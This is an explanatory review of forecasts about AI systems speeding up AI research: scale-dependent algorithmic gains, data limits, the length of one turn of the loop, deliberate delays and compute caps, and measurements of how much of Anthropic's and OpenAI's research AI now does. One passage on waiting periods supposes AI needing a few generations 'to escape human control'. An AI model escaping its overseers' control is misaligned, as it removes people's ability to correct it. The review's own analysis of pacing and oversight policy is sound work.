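The most important reply may be that experiments can be smaller. If tests at a thousandth of full size predict full-size results, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Human researchers already rely on small tests, and Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind leaves σ unchanged. Smaller experiments would loosen the limit only if AI systems became steadily better than people at predicting full-size results from small tests.

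### Improvements that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distrust small tests. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers with one modern component at a time swapped for an older one, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

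The rest seems to depend on scale. They compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that many language researchers used before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed only a factor of 2.6. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

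Some gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale, which matters for the loop because a company with fixed chips can't keep enlarging its training runs. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models that use the same Transformer design but more computation every year. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Estimates of r that count this kind of growth as research progress are too high for a period when chips are fixed. Improvements would also be harder to find, because a change that helps greatly in a large model may look useless or even harmful in a small-scale test.

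However, none of the networks in their own experiments had more than about 30 million adjustable numbers, so the 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation. The study also covered only pretraining up to 2023, so it left out the reinforcement learning behind many later gains.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence weakens the case for an explosion with a fixed supply of chips, but thinks the effect is probably small. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months against their own recent methods, rather than against an LSTM, so training runs have little time to grow and inflate the result.

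In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient. For a fair test with fixed chips, the company should instead try the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the real gain is 2.5-fold.

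On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold is about a quarter less than 3.3-fold, so r would also be about a quarter lower, and an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Training runs would grow less over a gap of a few months. Davidson is probably right that comparisons with recent methods avoid most of the distortion that Gundlach and colleagues found, but estimates of r are so close to 1 that even a modest correction could change whether r is above 1.

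### Kaplan's account of recent progress

In a December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). This suggests that larger training runs have not been the main source of recent gains. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum comment in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

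Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs of this size, which suggests that algorithms have not improved only because training runs kept growing. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if most of the computing goes into finding better algorithms and much less into the final runs that use them.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The total doesn't show how much went to experiments. But Anthropic's algorithms improved while its supply of chips was growing very fast, so Kaplan's evidence makes training compute look like a weaker limit but doesn't help much in judging whether experiment compute is one.

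Tadepalli points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, extra chips become more valuable, and a company has a strong reason to buy them. AI labour and experiment compute then grow together, so its records may never cleanly separate their effects. Tadepalli's simulations of efficiency and capability met both conditions for acceleration 49% of the time, but they don't help here because Tadepalli deliberately left shortages of training and experiment compute out of the model.

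### Data

AI researchers also need data to train their models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design.

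The comparison probably exaggerates the role of data in the largest models. A small network can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits more from carefully chosen text than a large one, which can learn almost anything useful. Patel and Han also think that better model design mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't detect.

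Still, if most of the gains came from data, the loop could run short of it. People are not producing another internet's worth of text, and filtering a fixed collection can improve it only so much. AI companies widely use synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), but Patel and Han did not test how well it works. Cunningham and colleagues expect data for the later stages of training to be easier to expand, since AI systems could help build the practice tasks that reinforcement learning uses. They also cite an argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

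Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could find many data improvements by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. That seems right, but every comparison takes computing power. To the extent that researchers rely on this method, a shortage of data becomes a shortage of computing power for experiments.

### Human judgement and results that are hard to check

AI systems may do most research tasks well but still lack what researchers call taste, a sense of which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. If people must keep doing 10% of the work, and the rest can't go ahead without it, research can become at most ten times as fast, or a hundred times if they keep only 1%. A better model can therefore help by shrinking the human share as well as by working faster. Cunningham and colleagues collect mixed evidence on AI systems' taste. In one study, reviewers rated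 research ideas from AI highly compared with those from people, while another found that AI systems were weak at both judgement and execution.

A shortage of judgement makes a shortage of chips worse, because a laboratory that picks poor ideas wastes computing power testing them. AI systems with better judgement than people would therefore be one of the best ways to get more progress from a fixed supply of chips.

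Judgement matters most where results are hard to check. A computer can measure in seconds whether a routine runs faster, but a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new architecture is better. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with that second kind of work. This is a serious problem for the loop if the past is a guide. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. AI systems could find hundreds of small, checkable improvements and still miss the next change of that size, or propose it without an affordable way to show that it works.

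### Growth spurts and narrow capabilities

If AI helps with some parts of model training much more than others, progress may come in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, half for a part that AI can improve and half for a part it can't. Suppose also that AI halves the cost of the first part every month.

| Month | Total cost | Gain in efficiency that month |
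|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | – |
| 1 | $75 million | 33% |
| 2 | $62.5 million | 20% |
| 3 | $56.3 million | 11% |
| 4 | $53.1 million | 6% |

In this example, training can never become more than twice as efficient while AI improves only one part of it, even if AI keeps improving that part as fast as ever. A forecaster who extended the first month's gain for a year would wrongly expect training to become about 30 times as efficient. Rapid gains resume only if AI starts to improve the other part too. They end even sooner if a component is already close to its physical limit.

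Progress might also speed up only in the skills the loop depends on. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad ones that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Broad capabilities could lag if there is much less data on practical work, such as managing a building site.

The gap might not last. A narrow system used only to raise benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help with almost every other kind of work.

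### Slower loops through money, chips and factories

All these limits are tightest when the supply of chips is fixed, but the supply will grow because better models bring in money for more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still get most of their money from investors, so this loop depends partly on investors' expectations of future models.

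Anthropic's spending can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. It was close to $40 billion a year in late 2026, and four more years of such growth would take it to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of the US economy. Local opposition also slows data centre construction, and in the United States it led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI can also help to design better chips, as AlphaEvolve does at Google. A better design makes new chips more powerful but doesn't improve those already installed. Manufacturers still have to produce the new chips, and data centres have to find room and electricity for them. If design and production each take a year, AI that designs a chip instantly only halves the wait.

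The slowest loop would run through factories. If AI systems and robots could build chip plants, power stations and the machines inside them, the supply of chips could start to accelerate. That requires broad capabilities, including skill at physical work, so faster AI research alone wouldn't start this loop.

Together, these loops could accelerate progress even if none is strong enough to do so alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, progress accelerates when the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops sum to more than 1. They roughly estimate the software loop's strength at 0.56 in 2026, so the economic loops would have to add more than 0.44. They don't yet have the data to say whether the economic loops are that strong. This acceleration would depend on how fast people can build data centres and factories, so it could bring forward a milestone ten years away much more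 than one only two years away.

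## How long does one turn of the loop take?

An improvement to AI speeds up AI research only once researchers use a system that contains it. If an improvement takes six months to reach them, the loop can't turn more than twice a year, however many chips a company has. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the length of one full turn the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In an epidemic, it is the average time between a person catching a disease and passing it on.

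### What continuous equations hide

The growth equation that economists apply to AI research treats progress as continuous. Each tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one, as if a bank added interest to an account at every instant. This simplification is usually harmless when growth is exponential, but Ord shows that it can change the result completely when growth is faster than exponential.

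Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level. If the gains feed back continuously, capability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If they feed back only once a year, capability reaches 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806, and about 3.3 million after the fifth. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite at every date.

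If every turn of the loop takes the same amount of time, capability remains finite at any given date. Only four six-month turns fit into two years, so even if each one multiplies capability by a million, the result is finite. But if the turns take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, their lengths add up to 12 months, so infinitely many fit into one year. Capability would then pass every level before the year ended, even if each turn added only one point.

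| Turn | Finished, with six-month turns | Finished, with halving turns | Length of the halving turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| 2 | Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| 3 | Month 18 | Month 10.5 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | Month 24 | Month 11.25 | 23 days |
| 10 | Month 60 | Month 11.99 | 9 hours |
| 20 | Month 120 | Just before month 12 | 30 seconds |

Ord proves that a stepwise loop reaches infinity at a finite date only if its turns take a finite total time and its gains add up without limit. Turns can keep getting shorter and still fail the first condition. For example, suppose each turn takes six months divided by its number, so the turns take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months and so on, approaching zero. The first 100 turns take about 31 months, the first 1,000 take about 45, and the total grows without limit. Such a loop can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large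 the gain from each turn.

Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is normal in the stepwise version, though it is a rare special case in the continuous equations. Forecasters therefore can't infer from rising growth rates that a singularity is coming. If capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, it would grow about 310-fold in the first year but never become infinite.

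Timelines depend more on how short the turns can get than on whether growth could become infinite, because every milestone anyone forecasts is at a finite level. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of a turn can approach zero. He says growth may instead speed up while AI shortens the turns, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. Progress in the steady phase could still be many times faster than progress by human researchers alone.

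Burtsev reaches a similar limit by a different argument. In this model, adding staff and chips makes research faster, but the effect of an early improvement can't multiply by more than the loop's reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect grows at most 1.5-fold every six months. Cutting the cycle to three months raises the six-month maximum to 2.25-fold, which no amount of extra spending could achieve with the longer cycle.

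### The parts of one turn

AI companies don't routinely publish how long their development cycles take, so the durations in the table are invented to show how the parts combine. Ord suggests requiring companies to report generation times for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Days now | Days with much better AI | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas and writing code | 20 | 2 | Very little, if AI does the work |
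| Small experiments | 40 | 20 | Chips, and how well small tests predict large ones |
| Pretraining | 100 | 70 | Chips and the efficiency of training |
| Reinforcement learning | 30 | 20 | The time the model needs to attempt long tasks |
| Testing | 15 | 12 | Faults that take time to appear, and fixed waiting periods |
| Deployment to researchers | 5 | 1 | Security checks and people's habits |
| Total | 210 | 125 | |

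In this example, AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, but the whole turn gets only 40% shorter.

Small experiments can be very quick. Karpathy's agent averaged about one every four minutes. But improvements that appear only at scale need large tests. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives as examples the Transformer and the mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of input uses only part of the network.

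Pretraining is the hardest stage to judge, because a company can use more efficient methods either to finish sooner, which shortens the turn, or to build a better model, which increases the gain per turn. Companies have mostly built better models, but fast software progress would give them a reason to train for less time. If efficiency doubled every month, a company would do better to wait three months and train for one than to start a four-month run today. The later run would use a quarter of the computation, but its methods would be eight times as efficient, so it would produce a model with twice the effective compute by the same date.

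Turns could also get longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in computing power lengthens the time between starting a project and deploying the product. If a company relied on ever larger training runs, each turn would take longer than the last unless faster research made up for it.

More capable models may also need more testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that some problems are hard to find in a short test, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together or when one copy works for a long time.

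Model release dates are a poor guide to generation time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, only 41 days after Opus 4.7, but companies can work on several models at once. If a company starts a four-month training run every month, it finishes a model every month, yet an idea that goes into a new run still takes at least four months to produce a better research assistant. Researchers may also start using a model well before its release. To measure generation time, a company would have to record when it adopted an improvement and when its researchers began using a model that contained it.

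### Fast turns and slow turns

A company can improve its AI without waiting for a new model, for example by giving an existing model better prompts or training it further. Ord estimates that the loops that contribute to AI progress take anywhere from seconds (redesigning the software around a model) to months (better pretraining) to decades (replacing the machines that print chips).

These fast turns can produce large gains. Forethought cites an analysis of improvements made after pretraining, which found that a single improvement often raised performance in a particular area as much as five times the training computation would, and occasionally as much as about a hundred times. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its programming score without a new underlying model.

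But the fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Ord expects that an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools would quickly run out of improvements if its model stayed the same. A new model may allow more improvements, so the fast loops would supplement each slow turn, not replace it.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, examines how much the slow turns would delay an intelligence explosion. Davidson concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it, since companies could make their training runs progressively shorter.

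In Davidson's simulations, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining if the first training run after full automation lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if that run lasts 30 days. Unless the other inputs are very extreme, the explosion lasts more than 10 months with a 100-day first run and more than 7 months with a 30-day one. His theoretical analysis gives smaller slowdowns because it assumes training runs have already become very short by the time the simulation begins.

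The 100 and 30 days are assumptions, so the accuracy of the result depends on how long runs actually last. A slowdown of this size would stretch a four-month explosion to a year, which could delay a milestone late in the takeoff by eight months. It would not change the date of full automation, because the simulation starts at that point.

### Delays that companies choose

Companies can also make turns longer on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that AI development should slow down enough for companies to handle it safely, but not stop. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

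As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The six-week delay has much less effect than the other step, though it sounds larger, in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

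The figure is so small because Anthropic's researchers and their current AI models keep finding improvements during the six-week delay, and pretraining can use all of them when it starts. annawang calls this build-up an algorithmic overhang. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given its researchers had it arrived on time.

A simplified calculation, which is not the project's own, gives a similar figure. Suppose the new model would make research 5% faster than the current model does. If it arrives 42 days late, the company loses 5% of 42 days' progress, or about two days. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the company loses 21 days of progress at the old pace, which takes 14 days to make up at the new pace. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how strong the loop is. It would also be much larger if the delayed model were the first with dangerous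 capabilities, since those capabilities could then arrive almost six weeks late.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. If so, even a two-day delay might be an overestimate. Another reader replies that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which should slow the research itself.

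Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's figure, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival with the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly changing.

A waiting period slows progress more than a single delay because it applies to every new model. Researchers always have to work with a slightly older model, which holds them back more as models improve faster. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises a 14-day wait as far too short. Even if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and all progress stops during each wait, the waits would add only 84 days in total.

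The real gain is probably smaller, because research would continue with the best model already in use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait postpones it by 126 days. In both cases the delay is only two to three times the length of the wait.

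A limit on computing power would have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research. That share is 64% in their example company. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

| Measure | What it postpones | Modelled delay |
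|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |
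| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

The first five rows are Lifland's medians, and the last is from Larsen and Dean. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier, so its effect depends partly on what Anthropic counts as an advance.

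A cap on AI R&D compute has the largest effect because it slows the search for improvements every day, while a deployment lag only delays their use. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits.

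## How much of AI research do AI systems do now?

The strength of the feedback loop depends first on how much of the research AI systems do. AI companies publish many figures on this, most of them impressive. These figures measure different things, and the ones that are easiest to collect are the least informative about the speed of research.

### Four measures that can disagree

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. An AI system then starts writing 90% of the code. The researcher still spends 10 hours a week explaining what the code should do and checking it.

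AI now writes 90% of the code, but coding is only twice as fast. The labour uplift is even smaller, at about 1.3 times, because the researcher now does 40 hours' worth of work in 30. The share of research that AI leads may be zero, because the researcher still chooses and supervises every task.

If a better model cut the explaining and checking to 2 hours, coding would be ten times as fast as before AI and the labour uplift would rise to 1.8. The share of code written by AI would stay at 90%, so a forecaster who tracked only that share would miss the speedup.

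### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. People wrote only part of the rest by hand, since it also includes code that ordinary programs generated and lines that Anthropic couldn't trace to Claude. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

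Code per engineer has no such ceiling. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 was 8 times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and ignores the quality. The October filing reports over 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. That would mean code per engineer rose almost sixfold in three months if both figures measure the same thing, but they may not, since the filing refers to code contributed and the earlier post to code merged.

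Anthropic also estimates that Claude led about 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude did not reach full autonomy in any category, but it at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work.

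This measure is more relevant to the feedback loop than a count of lines of code. But Claude is rating itself, and a share of tasks doesn't show how much more staff can get done. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now take none, staff can do about 1.35 times as much. Claude's help with the other tasks would add to that, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

| Measure | Figure | Period | What Anthropic counted |
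|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into production |
| Share of code | over 90% | September 2026 | Code contributions |
| Code per engineer | 8 times 2024 | April–June 2026 | Lines merged per day |
| Code per engineer | over 45 times 2024 | July–September 2026 | Code contributed per day |
| Output per person | about 4 times | March 2026 | Median estimate of 130 research staff |
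| Research led by AI | about 26% | August 2026 | Tasks, as rated by Claude |

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown this produces 3.1 times as much science. The total includes time that agents spend on dead ends. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more computing power by then, which would have raised the number anyway.

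### Trials with real developers

A randomised trial can show what the same people would have achieved without AI, which company statistics can't. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. It decided at random which of their tasks they could use AI for, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

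The slowdown result is out of date. The developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some had little practice with AI tools. They also misjudged their own speed, which is more worrying because much of the later evidence consists of similar self-estimates.

METR found it hard to repeat the trial with newer tools. In a follow-up that METR (2026) described in February, some developers were so reluctant to work without AI that it affected which tasks they brought. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much by hand. If developers hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most, the study underestimates the benefit. A progress report by METR (2026) notes that many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes tasks harder to time. If someone works on three tasks at once and finishes them in two hours, each seems to have taken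 two hours, though the average is 40 minutes per task.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that avoids both problems. METR gives every participant the same task and a randomly chosen AI model. In a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

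This gain is relative to an older AI model, so the gain over having no AI should be larger. The comparison with an older model also matters more for the loop, which depends on how much each new model adds. But the pilot covered only one task, of the kind that AI does best, where timing the result immediately shows whether a change helped. The gain across research as a whole could be much smaller than 1.8.

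### Benchmarks and everyday tasks

AI models have improved very quickly on tests of research skills. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, cites a 2024 finding from METR's RE-Bench benchmark that AI had not surpassed experts on eight-hour AI research coding tasks. Another benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% fifteen months later.

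Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as a real gain in training speed, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison with people is fairer, and Claude is now far ahead of skilled people on this narrow kind of work.

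As models solve the hardest existing questions, evaluators have to build new ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In November 2026, they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse on work that required judgement. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

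AI agents look less capable in everyday work inside the companies than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once (Fortune, 2026).

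In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such data should replace extrapolations from benchmarks. Benchmark scores suggest that by September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. In Naam's analysis, that is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal records, about 12 minutes.

The gap is a good reason to distrust the 26.7-hour figure, but the 12-minute figure can also mislead. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them, however short the tasks are, and a slightly worse agent never reaches 80%. An agent that finishes nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks unaided can still save a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot.

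### Asking the staff

Surveys are one attempt to measure labour uplift directly. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. It is their median estimate of how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. In an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to a forum post by wunan. The higher mean suggests that a few people reported very large gains.

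In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure. His main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic knew what it meant. Taken literally, it means the company would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Greenblatt calls this kind of speedup serial labour acceleration. It is worth much more than four times as many staff, who would duplicate some of each other's work. The literal claim is also stronger than saying that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, because people with AI choose tasks that AI is good at.

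Greenblatt guessed that the true uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He estimated how a fourfold uplift would affect AI progress using his rule for combining labour and compute, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55. Four times the labour then makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast. Since he attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. By the same steps, an uplift of 1.55 speeds up overall progress by only about 18%.

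Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be 40 if the observed uplift was 4. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of about 5.3 would be enough, so he suspected that the survey answers mostly reflected a general impression.

The answer affects timeline forecasts. If Greenblatt had believed in a true fourfold uplift, his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years. This would have been mostly because AI was already more capable than he thought, and less because he expected faster progress afterwards.

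In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited another staff survey as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey did little to support it, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Such surveys are therefore weak evidence in either direction, and not only because staff exaggerate.

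In May, a larger survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Speed is the difference AI makes to how long a task takes, and value is what a person's team or managers would care about. The two can differ widely when AI makes new work possible. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on them, so Anthropic gained something, but much less than four years of an engineer's most useful work.

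### From lines of code to research

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out the uplift from what staff produced, without relying on what they believed. The simplest version of the calculation is:

labour uplift = *M*^β

Here *M* is the factor by which code output has risen, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa takes β to be one half. An eightfold rise in code output then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, and that a line of code written with AI is worth as much as one written before it.

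It also assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, this time between code and the rest of a researcher's work. Kwa shows that the uplift is almost the same if σ is 0.5 or 2. If σ is 0.5, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so researchers will have moved time away from coding. To still produce eight times the code, they would have needed AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If σ is 2, they will have moved most of their time into coding, and a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold output.

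The table adds the results of putting the later 45-fold figure into the same equations.

| σ | Coding speed-up (8 times the code) | Labour uplift | Coding speed-up (45 times the code) | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 | 550 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 | 23 | 12.2 |

The close agreement for the eightfold figure is partly luck, because σ matters least when output has risen about 7.4-fold. At 45-fold, the uplift could be anywhere from under 4 to over 12, depending on σ. The larger figure is therefore less informative, even without considering what the extra code is for.

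Kwa's assumption about the value of a line of code is the weak one. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for that lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without access to AI added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has become that much wordier, the uplift is only about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code of little use because it has become easy or fun. Kwa mentions a web page for viewing agents' work and a tool that draws a project's dependencies, which nobody would have built by hand.

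But AI also helps with work other than coding. If it makes that work even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone and notes that others at METR disagree.

Kwa's 2.5 and Greenblatt's 1.55 are estimates of the same quantity made a few months apart, but the delay explains little of the difference. In the first quarter of 2026, just before Greenblatt wrote, Anthropic's code per person was already 5.8 times the old level, which gives 2.4 on Kwa's formula. The formula would give 1.55 if that code were worth only 2.4 times the old output, making an average line worth about 40% of what it used to be. That isn't absurd, since wordier code could account for a good part of the drop and tools that nobody needed could account for more.

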